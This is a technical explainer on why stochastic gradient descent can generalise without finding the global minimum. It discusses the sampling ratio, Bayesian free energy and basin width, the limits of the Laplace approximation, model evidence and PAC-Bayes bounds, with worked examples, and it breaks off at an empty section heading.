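# Why stochastic gradient descent can generalise without reaching the global minimum: undersampling, basin width and Bayes-optimal parameters

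## What is the puzzle, and when is a model undersampled?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is a method for fitting a model to data, and almost all the optimisers used in machine learning today are variants of it. It adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps, computing each step from a small random sample of the data. Large neural networks trained this way tend to do well on new data, even though SGD mostly moves towards lower error from wherever it starts, which seems a poor way to search for the best fit. In *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*, Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018) drew on Bayesian statistics and statistical physics to explain this. They argued that when a model has few training examples per parameter, the best fit to those examples is the wrong thing to look for, and the randomness in SGD tends to lead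 to something better.

### Loss, minima and curvature

A model here is a function with adjustable numbers called *parameters*. A straight line has two, the slope and the intercept. A network that guesses what a photograph shows from its pixels may have many millions. We write $\theta$ for the list of parameters and $N$ for their number.

To train the model, one collects $P$ examples with known answers and chooses a *loss* $l_i(\theta)$, a number that is large when the model gets example $i$ badly wrong and small when it gets it right. The *training error* is the average loss over those examples:

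$$u(\theta) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} l_i(\theta).$$

The *out-of-sample error* is the average loss on new examples from the same source. For classifiers, people often report the share of wrong answers instead. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, illustrate the difference between fitting known examples and predicting new ones with a shopper who has tasted a few mangoes and tries to tell good ones from bad by colour and softness. The shopper can check any rule against the mangoes already eaten, but this doesn't guarantee that the rule will hold for the next one. A model *generalises* when what it has learned also holds for new examples.

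We can picture the training loss as the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction for each parameter. The *global minimum* is the lowest point, or the set of lowest points if there are several. A *local minimum* is lower than everything near it, but there may be lower points elsewhere. The region around a minimum where the loss stays low is its *basin*. For linear regression and some other classical methods, the landscape is a single bowl, so walking downhill leads to the global minimum. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes the landscape of a deep network as having many local minima, plateaus and *saddle points*, where the ground rises in some directions and falls in others.

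The gradient $\nabla u$ is the list of slopes at the current point, and it points uphill. Plain gradient descent takes a step the opposite way, but computing the exact gradient means going through all $P$ examples every time. SGD makes do with a random batch $B_t$ of $b$ examples:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i\in B_t}\nabla l_i(\theta_t).$$

The *learning rate* $\eta$ sets the step size, and $b$ is the *batch size*. Practitioners often add a term that penalises large parameters. The *gradient noise* is the difference between the gradient on the batch and the gradient on all the training data. It grows as the batch shrinks and vanishes if every batch contains all the data. The update uses only the slope at the current point, and the full gradient is zero at both global and local minima, so nothing in the rule separates them.

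Minima differ in how steeply their sides rise, as well as in depth. The *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measures this steepness. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the curvature along one of them. Moving a small distance $d$ away from a minimum along such a direction raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda d^2$. A move of 0.1 therefore raises the loss by about 0.5 when $\lambda = 100$, but by only about 0.00005 when $\lambda = 0.01$. A minimum with small eigenvalues sits in a wide basin, and one with large eigenvalues sits in a narrow one. A negative eigenvalue means that the loss falls in that direction, so the point is a saddle.

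### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian statistics represents uncertainty about a parameter as a probability distribution over its possible values. For a coin with an unknown probability of heads, $p$, the *prior* is the distribution over $p$ before any tosses. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed tosses given $p$, which for $h$ heads in $n$ tosses is $p^h(1-p)^{n-h}$. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total probability is one, gives the *posterior*, the distribution over $p$ given the data.

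Suppose the coin comes up heads three times out of three. The likelihood is $p^3$, so the best-fitting value is $p = 1$. If the loss is the negative log of the probability the model assigned to each result, this is the global minimum, with a training loss of zero. But it is a bad prediction, because it rules out tails.

A Bayesian would average over the posterior instead. For a prior proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{a-1}$, the average is $(h+a)/(n+2a)$. Setting $a = 1$ gives a flat prior, under which every value of $p$ is equally likely. Setting $a = 10$ expresses a belief that most coins are roughly fair. Now suppose someone keeps tossing the same coin and has counted 180 heads after a total of 300 tosses.

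| Data | Best-fitting $p$ | Average, flat prior | Average, "roughly fair" prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tosses, 3 heads | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 300 tosses, 180 heads | 0.600 | 0.599 | 0.594 |

After three tosses, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and the best fit is worse than either average unless the coin is a trick one. After 300 tosses, the choice hardly matters.

The *Bayes-optimal prediction* is the average prediction over the whole posterior, and it has the lowest expected error if the model and the prior are right. Zhang, Saxe and colleagues also use "Bayes optimal parameters" to mean the parameters in whichever basin holds most of the posterior. A single setting only approximates the full average, and the approximation can be poor when data are few. With the flat prior and three heads, for example, the posterior peaks at $p = 1$ but its average is 0.80.

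### Examples per parameter

The coin has one parameter, so a few hundred tosses are enough to drown the prior. A network is different because $N$ is so large. Under the usual bell-curve prior, which favours small parameters, the logarithm of the posterior is a sum of $P$ terms from the data and $N$ terms from the prior. If someone doubles the data and doubles the network along with it, both sums double and the prior matters as much as before. The absolute number of examples is then the wrong thing to look at. The useful quantity is the *sampling ratio*

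$$\alpha = \frac{P}{N},$$

the number of training examples per parameter. A model is *undersampled* when $\alpha$ is around one or less, and $1/\alpha$ is its degree of undersampling. There is no sharp threshold.

For image recognition, Zhang, Saxe and colleagues put $P$ at around ten million images and $N$ at around a hundred million parameters, so $\alpha = 0.1$, or ten parameters for every image. These are order-of-magnitude estimates. The standard ImageNet competition set has about 1.3 million training images. With the ten million parameters that the same paper elsewhere gives for models in routine use, $\alpha$ would be 0.13, so parameters would still far outnumber images.

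The network in their own experiment was tiny by comparison, with 10 × 100 + 3 × (10 × 10) + 10 × 2 = 1,320 weights. It classified images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels as aeroplanes or cars. They trained it on 500 images, so $\alpha = 500/1320 \approx 0.38$. They had 12,000 suitable images, and using them all would have given $\alpha \approx 9$, which is not undersampled. They chose a small training set so that the network could fit every image in it, which let them compare minima with the same training error.

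The number of parameters is a crude measure of how flexible a model is, and *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) calls it "just a rough guideline to overparametrization". Sterkenburg and colleagues give the textbook example of the curves $\sin(cx)$, which have one parameter, $c$. Any number of points can be placed so that, however they are divided into two classes, some value of $c$ separates the classes. Three examples per parameter may therefore be plenty for one model and far too few for another. So $\alpha$ is a good guide to whether the prior still matters, but a much weaker guide to how badly a model will overfit, meaning fit accidents of the training set that do not recur in new data.

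### The puzzle as it stood in 2018

Classical statistics gives good reason to expect a model with ten parameters per example to generalise poorly. The standard theory guarantees that training error is a fair guide to error on new data only when the class of models is not too flexible, and large networks are extremely flexible. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues demonstrated this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained a network with about 1.65 million parameters on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, so $\alpha$ was about 0.03. Without the usual safeguards against overfitting, the network classified every training image and 85.75% of new images correctly. When they trained the same network again on random labels, it still fitted every training label, but its accuracy on new images was 9.78%, about what guessing would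 achieve.

So the same network, trained the same way to the same perfect score, can generalise well or not at all. Training error cannot be what distinguishes the two cases. (A perfect score also sits awkwardly with the idea that SGD misses the global minimum, at least for networks as overparameterised as this one.)

In 2018, though, most discussion of SGD still focused on the search for low training loss, and theory offered little hope that this search would succeed. Zhang, Saxe and colleagues thought it "highly implausible that SGD finds the global minimum", because a non-convex landscape with ten million dimensions is too big to search. The puzzle is why SGD produces such good models if it stops somewhere else.

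The usual answer was that other minima are nearly as good as the global one. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, used a result that physicists had derived for random functions of many variables. At a point where the slope is zero, the loss may curve up or down along each direction, and the point is a minimum only if the loss curves up along all of them. If each direction were a fair coin flip, which is cruder than the real calculation, the chance of a minimum with 1,000 directions would be one in $2^{1000}$. The exceptions are points whose loss is already close to the lowest possible, so it has little room to fall. Points with zero slope and high loss are therefore almost all saddles, and local minima have a loss close to that of the global minimum. Dauphin and colleagues tested this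 on small networks trained on shrunken images and found that the higher the loss at a point with zero slope, the larger the share of directions in which it curved downwards, as the theory predicts.

Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, reached a similar picture by relating a simplified network to a spin glass, a physics model of a disordered magnet. In their model, the local minima of a large network have losses in a narrow band just above that of the global minimum. Getting from one of them to the global minimum takes exponentially long, so "in practice finding the global minimum is not feasible", and there is little to gain from trying. The mapping relies on strong assumptions, including that the inputs along different paths through the network are independent. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical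 Physics*, still describe the assumptions behind this line of work as unverified for practical architectures.

Even if this picture is right, it explains only why SGD fits the training data well, not why the fit carries over to new data. Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with a single hidden layer on shrunken images of handwritten digits and compared training loss with loss on test images. Training loss predicted test loss less well in larger networks, with the correlation falling steadily from 0.76 for networks with 25 hidden units to 0.41 for networks with 500.

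Zhang, Saxe and colleagues cite this work as showing that deeper minima generalise worse than shallow ones, which is a stronger claim than the correlations support. The correlations are positive at every size, so a lower training loss still went with a lower test loss, only less reliably. But the weaker reading is enough to motivate the 2018 paper. If depth does not determine how well a solution predicts, some other property must matter, and Zhang and colleagues proposed width.

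They propose that when a model is undersampled, most of the posterior lies in the basin with the best trade-off between low training error and large width (physicists would call the combined quantity a free energy), which need not be the basin of the global minimum. The noise in SGD is strongest along the steep directions of the landscape, so it tends to push the parameters out of narrow basins and leave them in wide ones. They conclude that SGD tends to end up near the parameters that Bayesian inference favours, and that this is why it can produce models that predict well without reaching the global minimum.

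They were careful enough to write at one point that this only "partially" explains the success of SGD. The argument contains three claims that need separate tests:

- Bayesian inference prefers wide basins when data are scarce.
- SGD finds wide basins, because of the structure of its noise.
- This is why trained models generalise.

Any one of these could be false even if the others were true. Wide basins might contain most of the posterior probability while SGD settles elsewhere. Or SGD might reliably settle in wide basins, but the networks might predict well for another reason, such as their architecture or the regularity of the data.

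## Why can parameters that fit the training data less well be the better choice?

A posterior assigns probability to regions of parameter space, and any single point has zero probability. A region's probability depends on both its size and how well its parameters fit the data, so a large region of fairly good fits can be more probable than a tiny region of excellent ones. This is why Bayesian inference is said to favour wide basins. The 2018 paper gives a formula for how this balance between fit and size shifts with the number of examples per parameter.

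### From Bayes' rule to a free energy

Zhang and colleagues start from a regression problem, in which a model $f$ has to predict a number $y$ from an input $x$. They assume that the answers come from the model itself, with some unknown best parameters $\theta^*$, plus noise:

$$y_i = f(x_i,\theta^*) + \epsilon_i.$$

The noise stands for everything the model is too simple to capture. They give it a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and we use the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for all examples. If we define the loss as $l_i = (f(x_i,\theta)-y_i)^2/2\sigma^2$, the likelihood of the whole training set is proportional to $e^{-Pu(\theta)}$, because multiplying $P$ Gaussians adds their exponents $-l_i$, and $u$ is the average of the $P$ losses.

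The prior is a bell curve around zero, proportional to $e^{-\kappa\|\theta\|^2/2}$, where a larger $\kappa$ means a stronger preference for small parameters. Write $h(\theta) = \kappa\|\theta\|^2/2N$ for the prior penalty per parameter, so that the prior is $e^{-Nh}$. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior and using $N = P/\alpha$ gives the posterior:

$$p(\theta\mid\text{data}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{-Pu(\theta)-Nh(\theta)} = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\left(-P\left[u(\theta)+\frac{h(\theta)}{\alpha}\right]\right),$$

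where $Z$ makes the total probability one. The expression in square brackets is the training loss with the usual penalty on large parameters. The same steps work for a classifier if the loss is minus the log of the probability it gave to the right answer.

The Bayes-optimal prediction for a new input $\hat x$ is the model's output averaged over the posterior:

$$\langle\hat y\rangle = \int f(\hat x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\text{data})\,d\theta.$$

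Nobody can compute this integral directly for a large network. Zhang and colleagues use the *Laplace approximation*, which replaces the landscape around each minimum $\theta_q$ with a quadratic bowl that has the same depth and curvature. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, the posterior then falls off as $e^{-P\lambda d^2/2}$ at distance $d$, and the area under that curve is $\sqrt{2\pi/P\lambda}$. Steeper directions contribute less. Multiplying the areas for all $N$ directions gives the volume term of the basin:

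$$\left(\frac{2\pi}{P}\right)^{N/2}\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2\cdots\lambda_N}}.$$

The first factor is the same for every basin, so it drops out of any comparison. The second contains the width. With the entropy defined as

$$s = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\lambda_i,$$

the second factor equals $e^{Ns}$, or $e^{Ps/\alpha}$. Combining it with the height of the posterior at the minimum, the probability in the basin is proportional to $e^{-PF}$, where

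$$F = u + \frac{h-s}{\alpha}.$$

(Equations 11 and 12 of the 2018 paper have a minus sign in front of $h$. That contradicts the prior it starts from and the final formula in its equation 16, and it would make basins with large parameters more probable under a prior that favours small ones. The plus sign is correct.)

In physics, free energy is energy minus temperature times entropy. Ice has lower energy than liquid water but also lower entropy, so it is stable at low temperatures and melts at high ones. Here the training error $u$ takes the place of energy and $1/\alpha$ takes the place of temperature. Having few examples per parameter is like raising the temperature, so wide basins can have the lowest free energy despite a higher training error.

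### Two basins

Suppose a model has two basins with the same prior penalty $h$. Basin A has a training error of 0.10 and an entropy of −1. Basin B has a higher training error, 0.15, but also a higher entropy, 0. The geometric mean of the curvature eigenvalues is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ in A and 1 in B, so B is about 2.7 times as wide as A in a typical direction.

Since $h$ cancels, we can leave it out, which gives $F_A = 0.10 + 1/\alpha$ and $F_B = 0.15$. The basins tie when $1/\alpha = 0.05$, or $\alpha = 20$. For $P = 1{,}000$ examples, the table shows what happens on either side of the tie.

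| Examples per parameter α | Parameters N | A's advantage from fit | B's advantage from volume | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | $e^{50}$ | $e^{100}$ | B holds $e^{50}$ times as much probability |
| 20 | 50 | $e^{50}$ | $e^{50}$ | Tie |
| 40 | 25 | $e^{50}$ | $e^{25}$ | A holds $e^{25}$ times as much probability |

With 1,000 examples, A's advantage from fit is $1{,}000 \times 0.05 = 50$ in the exponent, a factor of about $5\times10^{21}$, however many parameters there are. B's advantage from volume grows with the number of parameters $P$, because each extra direction multiplies its volume relative to A's by 2.7. When $P$ is large, even a small difference in $F$ gives A or B almost all of the posterior probability.

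With these numbers, the wider basin is the better choice even with ten examples per parameter, which few people would call undersampled. The threshold is not universal, because two basins tie when $\alpha$ equals the difference in entropy divided by the difference in training error. If the gap in training error were 0.25 instead of 0.05, they would tie at $\alpha = 4$. The threshold also depends on the assumed noise $\sigma$. Because $u$ is the squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$, doubling $\sigma$ divides the original gap by four and moves the tie to $\alpha = 80$.

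At the other extreme, when $\alpha$ is small, the formula gives strange answers. For the small image classifier in the 2018 experiments, $\alpha \approx 0.38$, so the formula favours a basin whose entropy is higher by 1 even if its training error is up to 2.6 higher. But a two-class classifier that assigns 50% probability to each class for every image has a loss of only 0.69, so the formula could favour a basin of networks that have learned nothing. Real basins may differ less in entropy, since a model with more parameters than examples has many flat directions in every basin. Still, this is a reason to look closely at the derivation when $\alpha$ is small.

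### Earlier versions of the trade-off

Physicists had described learning as a trade-off between energy and entropy for decades. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) treats training as a noisy process that ends in a *Gibbs distribution*, in which a network has probability proportional to $e^{-E/T}$, where $E$ is its total training error and $T$ is a temperature. If the loss is minus a log probability and $T = 1$, the Gibbs factor is the Bayesian likelihood. At other temperatures, the derivation above still holds with $T/\alpha$ in place of $1/\alpha$, so noisier training and scarcer data have the same effect on which basin is most probable. This does not establish that SGD has a temperature in this sense.

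Seung and colleagues found that to reduce the out-of-sample error by a fixed amount in a very large network, the number of examples has to grow in proportion to the number of weights, so $\alpha$ is again the relevant quantity. They also found that when the network cannot represent a rule exactly, the out-of-sample error does not always rise with temperature, so accepting a worse fit to the training data can give better predictions. This result is for *perceptrons*, single-layer models that add up weighted inputs, and it concerns the temperature of the whole distribution rather than the width of any one basin.

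*Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* (Haussler, Kearns and colleagues) made part of this approach rigorous for models that can represent only a finite number of functions. It defines entropy as the logarithm of the number of functions with a given out-of-sample error. Suppose a model with $N$ parameters can represent at most $2^N$ functions, each giving yes-or-no answers. A function that is no better than guessing fits $P$ random examples with probability $2^{-P}$, so on average at most $2^{N-P}$ such functions fit them all. With 100 parameters and 200 examples, that is practically none. With 50 examples, it could be as many as $2^{50}$, so a perfect fit is weak evidence that a function is any good.

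In statistics, the same trade-off appears in how Bayesians compare models. The *evidence* for a model, also called its marginal likelihood, is the probability it gave to the observed data before seeing them, averaged over the prior:

$$p(\text{data}\mid\text{model}) = \int p(\text{data}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

In *Bayesian Interpolation*, MacKay (1992) split the evidence for a model into the likelihood at the best fit and an *Occam factor*, named after the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. For one parameter, the Occam factor is the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. If a parameter could have been anywhere in a range of 10 and the data confine it to a range of 0.1, the factor is 1/100. MacKay describes this as starting with 100 smaller models, of which one survived. The more finely a model's parameters must be tuned to fit the data, the more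 the Occam factor penalises it.

The evidence for a model is the sum of contributions from all its basins, and the free energy measures how much one basin contributes. MacKay used the same mathematics to compare models that Zhang and colleagues used to compare basins within one model. In a comment on the blog post *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), MacKay described energy and entropy as one of several complementary languages for this idea, along with Occam factors and the lengths of coded messages.

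MacKay also tested the approach on neural networks in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* (1991), where he trained a hundred networks of varying complexity on the same curve-fitting problem. The networks that fitted the training data best did not predict best. The evidence, which he calculated without using the test data, correlated very well with the test error when he gave different groups of weights their own priors, but much less well when he used a single prior for all of them.

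### Smith and Le's logistic regression

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, brought the evidence back into the debate about why SGD works. In the notation used here, their approximation for the contribution of one minimum is

$$-\ln(\text{evidence}) \approx P\left(u+\frac{h}{\alpha}\right)+\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{P\lambda_i}{\kappa}.$$

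The first term measures the depth of the minimum, and the second is minus the log of the Occam factor, which compares the curvature from the data with the curvature of the prior. The right-hand side equals $PF + \tfrac{N}{2}\ln(P/\kappa)$. The term $\tfrac{N}{2}\ln(P/\kappa)$ is the same for every minimum of a given model, so ranking minima by evidence gives the same order as ranking them by free energy. This term matters when comparing models of different sizes or with different priors.

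They tried this on a problem small enough to compute everything. They took 800 MNIST images of handwritten digits, half zeros and half ones, and trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell them apart. The model has one weight for each of the 784 pixels plus a bias, so $\alpha = 800/785 \approx 1.02$. They ran the task once with correct labels and once with random labels, and tested the trained classifiers on 10,000 other images.

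Like the large network on CIFAR-10, the classifier memorised random labels when regularisation (the penalty on large weights) was weak, even though it generalised well from correct ones, so the effect does not require a deep network. Smith and Le then compared the evidence for the classifier with the evidence for a model that gives each digit a probability of 50% whatever the image. With random labels, the 50% model had higher evidence at every strength of regularisation. The classifier had higher evidence at moderate strengths when the labels were correct, and the strength with the highest evidence also gave the lowest test loss.

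This is good support for using the evidence to decide whether a trained model can be trusted, since Smith and Le computed it on the training data alone. It is weaker support for the wide-basin explanation, because the loss of a logistic regression has only one basin. They compared one minimum for each setting of the labels and regularisation. The evidence also tracked the test loss, which penalises confident mistakes, rather than accuracy. With correct labels and weak regularisation, the classifier already labelled new images accurately but was overconfident, and its evidence was worse than that of guessing. Stronger regularisation improved the loss without any significant gain in accuracy.

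Smith and Le could not compute the Hessian for deep networks. They cited other researchers' finding that its largest eigenvalue is bigger after training on random labels. The direction of this difference agrees with their account, but the finding does not measure the Bayesian evidence.

### Is the quadratic approximation safe when data are scarce?

Zhang and colleagues justify the Laplace approximation by noting that the number of examples $P$ and the number of parameters $N$ are both very large, with a fixed ratio. That justification does not hold in general. In the textbook result, the number of parameters is fixed, so adding examples concentrates the posterior in an ever smaller region where the quadratic, bowl-shaped approximation is accurate. When the number of parameters grows with the number of examples, the posterior does not tighten in the same way. It may still be narrow in each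 direction, but a typical point is off-centre in all $N$ directions at once, and small errors from the curve being slightly lopsided or flat-bottomed add up.

Katsevich (2023), in *The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions*, proved that the distance between the true posterior and its Gaussian approximation, measured by the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event, scales as $N/\sqrt{P}$. Earlier guarantees required $N^3$ to be much smaller than $P$. The new analysis requires only $N^2$ to be much smaller than $P$, and a logistic regression example shows that this condition cannot be relaxed in general.

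If the ratio $\alpha = P/N$ is fixed, $N^2/P = N/\alpha$ grows without limit as $N$ increases. For the 2018 paper's small classifier, $N^2/P$ is about 3,500, and for its estimate of a large image model ($10^8$ parameters, $10^7$ images) it is a billion. Even the two-basin example fails the test, with $N^2/P = 10$ at $\alpha = 10$. With 100 parameters, it would need far more than 10,000 examples to bring $N^2/P$ far below 1.

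The free energy needs only the volume of the basin, not an accurate picture of the whole posterior, but estimating that volume has the same problem. *The Laplace asymptotic expansion in high dimensions* (Katsevich, 2024) shows that the corrections to the quadratic formula for the integral come in powers of $N^2/P$, and gives an example where they are that large. The first correction is therefore of order $N/\alpha$, while the entropy contributes $Ns$ to the exponent, so both grow in proportion to $N$ when $\alpha$ is fixed. As a rough guide, when $s$ is of order one, the error is about $1/\alpha$ times the entropy term. This is tolerable at 20 examples per parameter, but at one or fewer, which is the regime that the 2018 argument is about, the error can be as large as the entropy.

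If the corrections are similar in every basin, they cancel when basins are compared, although nothing guarantees that. The condition on $N^2$ describes what can happen in general, so particular problems may behave better. *A unified theory of the high-dimensional Laplace approximation* (Katsevich and Spokoiny, 2025) derives error bounds tailored to the problem. In one example, where hidden causes are inferred from indirect measurements, the bounds do not depend on the number of parameters. A neural network would need its own proof of this kind, which would also have to address the standard assumptions that there is one best minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Neither assumption is true of a typical large network.

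The trade-off between fit and volume does not depend on the Laplace approximation, because the exact probability in any region $R$ is the integral of $e^{-P(u+h/\alpha)}$ over $R$, which depends on both. But the Hessian at the bottom of a basin may not measure its volume accurately. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation ignores the shape of a basin beyond its curvature, and suggest borrowing methods from molecular physics to measure volumes directly.

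### Counting the basins

The free energy compares one basin with another, but there may be a great many of each kind. If $e^{Nc}$ basins share the same free energy $F$, their combined probability is proportional to

$$e^{Nc}\,e^{-PF} = e^{-P(F - c/\alpha)}.$$

The number of basins therefore adds a second entropy, $c$, to the entropy from each basin's width. In the two-basin example at $\alpha = 10$, B is $e^{50}$ times as probable as A. If there were more than $e^{50}$ basins like A for every one like B, the narrow basins would together hold most of the probability, although each would still be far less probable than B. With 100 parameters, $c$ only needs to exceed 0.5 for this to happen.

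Some of this multiplicity is harmless. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with their weights, gives a different point in parameter space that computes the same function, and a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orderings. MacKay says to multiply the evidence by the number of such copies, but this doesn't affect comparisons between minima within a network, because each minimum generally has the same number of copies. The number of truly different minima at each level of free energy could change the answer. The spin-glass picture of the loss suggests that this number can be huge, and the 2018 formula does not include it.

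*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple case where missing the copies leads to the wrong answer. The data are scattered around $\sin(w)$, and the prior on $w$ is uniform over an interval. Because the sine repeats, widening the interval brings in more equally good values of $w$, and the evidence stays roughly constant. The Laplace approximation includes only one of the peaks, so its estimate of the evidence keeps falling as the interval widens.

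### The best basin and the best prediction

If the model and the prior are right, the posterior probability of a basin is the chance that the true parameters lie in it, so the basin with the lowest free energy is the most likely to contain them. But the most probable choice can predict worse than the average over the posterior, as with the coin that came up heads three times.

When one basin holds nearly all the probability, the prediction averaged over the posterior can be close to the prediction from the parameters at the bottom of the basin. The two are the same for a model that is linear in its parameters, because the errors on either side of the centre cancel, but they need not be the same for a neural network. Most of the probability also lies away from the bottom, so the parameters at the bottom fit better than almost any sample from the posterior. In the quadratic approximation, a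 typical sample has a penalised training loss, $u + h/\alpha$, that is $1/(2\alpha)$ higher than at the bottom. At $\alpha = 10$ this difference is 0.05, as large as the gap in training error between A and B.

Haussler, Kearns and colleagues (1991), in *Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves Using Bayesian, Statistical Physics and VC Dimension Methods*, calculated how much averaging can reduce error when a perceptron learns from another perceptron drawn at random from the prior. The Bayesian method takes a vote among all perceptrons that fit the examples, weighted by the posterior. When the number of examples per parameter, $\alpha$, is large, the vote has an error rate of about $0.44/\alpha$, while a single perceptron picked at random from those that fit has an error rate of about $0.62/\alpha$. At 20 examples per parameter, the vote would be wrong on about 2.2% of new inputs and the single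 perceptron on about 3.1%, although both fit the training data perfectly. They also note that the vote may not match any single member of the model class, in which case no choice of parameters could reproduce it.

This affects how to interpret the 2018 conclusion, because SGD returns only one setting of the parameters. Even if it always found the basin with the lowest free energy, it would not get the benefit of averaging over many settings.

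### What if the model or the prior is wrong?

The Bayesian average is optimal on the assumption that the true parameters were drawn from the prior and that the model generated the data, which is unrealistic for neural networks. For convenience, the 2018 derivation treats whatever the model cannot represent as independent Gaussian noise, although the errors of a model that is too simple depend systematically on the input.

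*PAC-Bayes* theory offers a version of the trade-off that does not need this assumption. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) It applies to any distribution $q$ over parameters, however someone arrived at it. Lotfi and colleagues state one of the earliest results, due to McAllester, as follows. For losses between 0 and 1, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random choice of training examples, every $q$ satisfies

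$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\text{out-of-sample error}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{q}[u] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior})+\ln(P/\delta)+2}{2P-1}}.$$

The term $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior})$ is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average over $q$ of the log of the ratio of $q$ to the prior. If the prior is uniform over some region and $q$ is uniform over a fraction $r$ of it, the divergence is $\ln(1/r)$, which is minus the log of MacKay's Occam factor. The penalty is therefore larger for a solution that works only in a smaller part of the region.

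Suppose there are 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$. A narrow solution has an average training error of 0.10 and occupies a fraction $e^{-200}$ of the prior region. Its penalty is 0.33, so the bound guarantees an out-of-sample error of at most 0.43. A wide solution has an average training error of 0.15 and occupies a fraction $e^{-20}$. Its penalty is 0.13, so its out-of-sample error is guaranteed to be at most 0.28. The wide solution therefore has the better guarantee, even though it fits the training data less well. The theorem holds even if the prior is wrong, as long as the examples are independent draws from one source and the prior is fixed before they are seen.

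The connection with Bayesian inference is closer than a resemblance. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, considered a related bound, which is smallest when

$$P\,\mathbb{E}_q[u] + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior})$$

is smallest. If the loss is minus the log probability of the right answer, the $q$ that achieves this is exactly the Bayesian posterior, and the minimum value is minus the log of the evidence. So there is a reason to want high evidence even if one does not believe the prior.

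The guarantee has limits, though. Log losses have no upper limit, because a model can give the right answer a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, notes that this rules out the simplest bounds. Germain and colleagues prove versions for some unbounded losses, but they need further assumptions about how often large losses occur. Their simplest bound that the Bayesian posterior minimises also contains a constant that does not shrink with more data. They can remove it by weighting the training error by $\sqrt{P}$ instead of $P$, but the distribution that minimises the new bound is flatter than the Bayesian posterior. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses a bound that contains an integral much like the evidence and does not require the loss to curve upwards in every direction.

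Undersampling also weakens the guarantee. If the divergence is $k$ per parameter, McAllester's penalty is roughly $\sqrt{k/2\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 0.38$, the penalty exceeds 1 once $k$ is above 0.76, which happens when the data narrow each parameter's range to less than about half of what the prior allowed. The bound is then uninformative for a loss that cannot exceed 1. We can still use it to judge which kind of solution is safer, but when a model has more parameters than examples, it often cannot guarantee that any solution is safe.

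Also, even if an upper bound on the error falls as the evidence rises, the error itself may not. Lotfi and colleagues looked for cases where higher evidence did not go with lower error and found them easily. They compared 25 image classifiers of different depths and widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes), using the Laplace approximation to the evidence. When the prior strongly favoured small weights, models with higher evidence tended to have higher test accuracy. As they weakened the prior, the correlation fell and became negative. The prior had little effect on the test accuracies.

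The formula for the evidence shows why. Weakening $\kappa$ from 100 to 0.001, the range tested, adds at most $\tfrac12\ln(10^5) \approx 5.8$ to the penalty for each parameter. The total penalty therefore grows most for the largest networks, whether or not they predict well. This failure does not affect the comparison of two basins in the same network, since both receive the same extra penalty. It does matter when using the evidence to explain why large networks generalise better than small ones.

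Another example from the same paper does not depend on the Laplace approximation or on a huge number of parameters. It uses 100 noisy points from a curve made of sine and cosine waves at nine frequencies, with small coefficients on the higher frequencies. It compares a model with all nine frequencies to one with only three, which cannot represent the true curve. The nine-frequency model fitted the true curve much better, but its log evidence was 28.9, compared with 53.8 for the three-frequency model. The evidence therefore favoured the worse predictor by a factor of about $e^{25}$.

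The cause was the prior, which allowed all coefficients to be equally large when the high-frequency ones were small. The evidence is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each data point after learning from the points before it. With a poor prior, the richer model predicts the first few points badly, and those low probabilities stay in the product even though the model later predicts better. The richer model predicted new points better after about 50 examples, but its evidence did not catch up until 297. With a prior that matched the true sizes of the coefficients, the nine-frequency model did well throughout.

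Lotfi and colleagues suggest scoring the model only on the later data points, rather than the early ones. In the image experiments, this *conditional* evidence rose with test accuracy for both strong and weak priors, with some exceptions among the largest networks, which were overconfident. But it loses some of the original idea's appeal, because it is close to checking predictions on held-out data, which requires no theory of basins.

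## What does basin width mean when weights can be rescaled and many directions are flat?

The free energy measures the width of a basin by the eigenvalues of the Hessian at its lowest point. In a neural network, rescaling the weights can change these eigenvalues without changing any prediction. Many of the eigenvalues are also zero, which makes the entropy formula infinite. Zhang and colleagues discussed both problems, but their answer to the rescaling problem is wrong, and they handled the zeros with a rule of thumb.

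### One function, many curvatures

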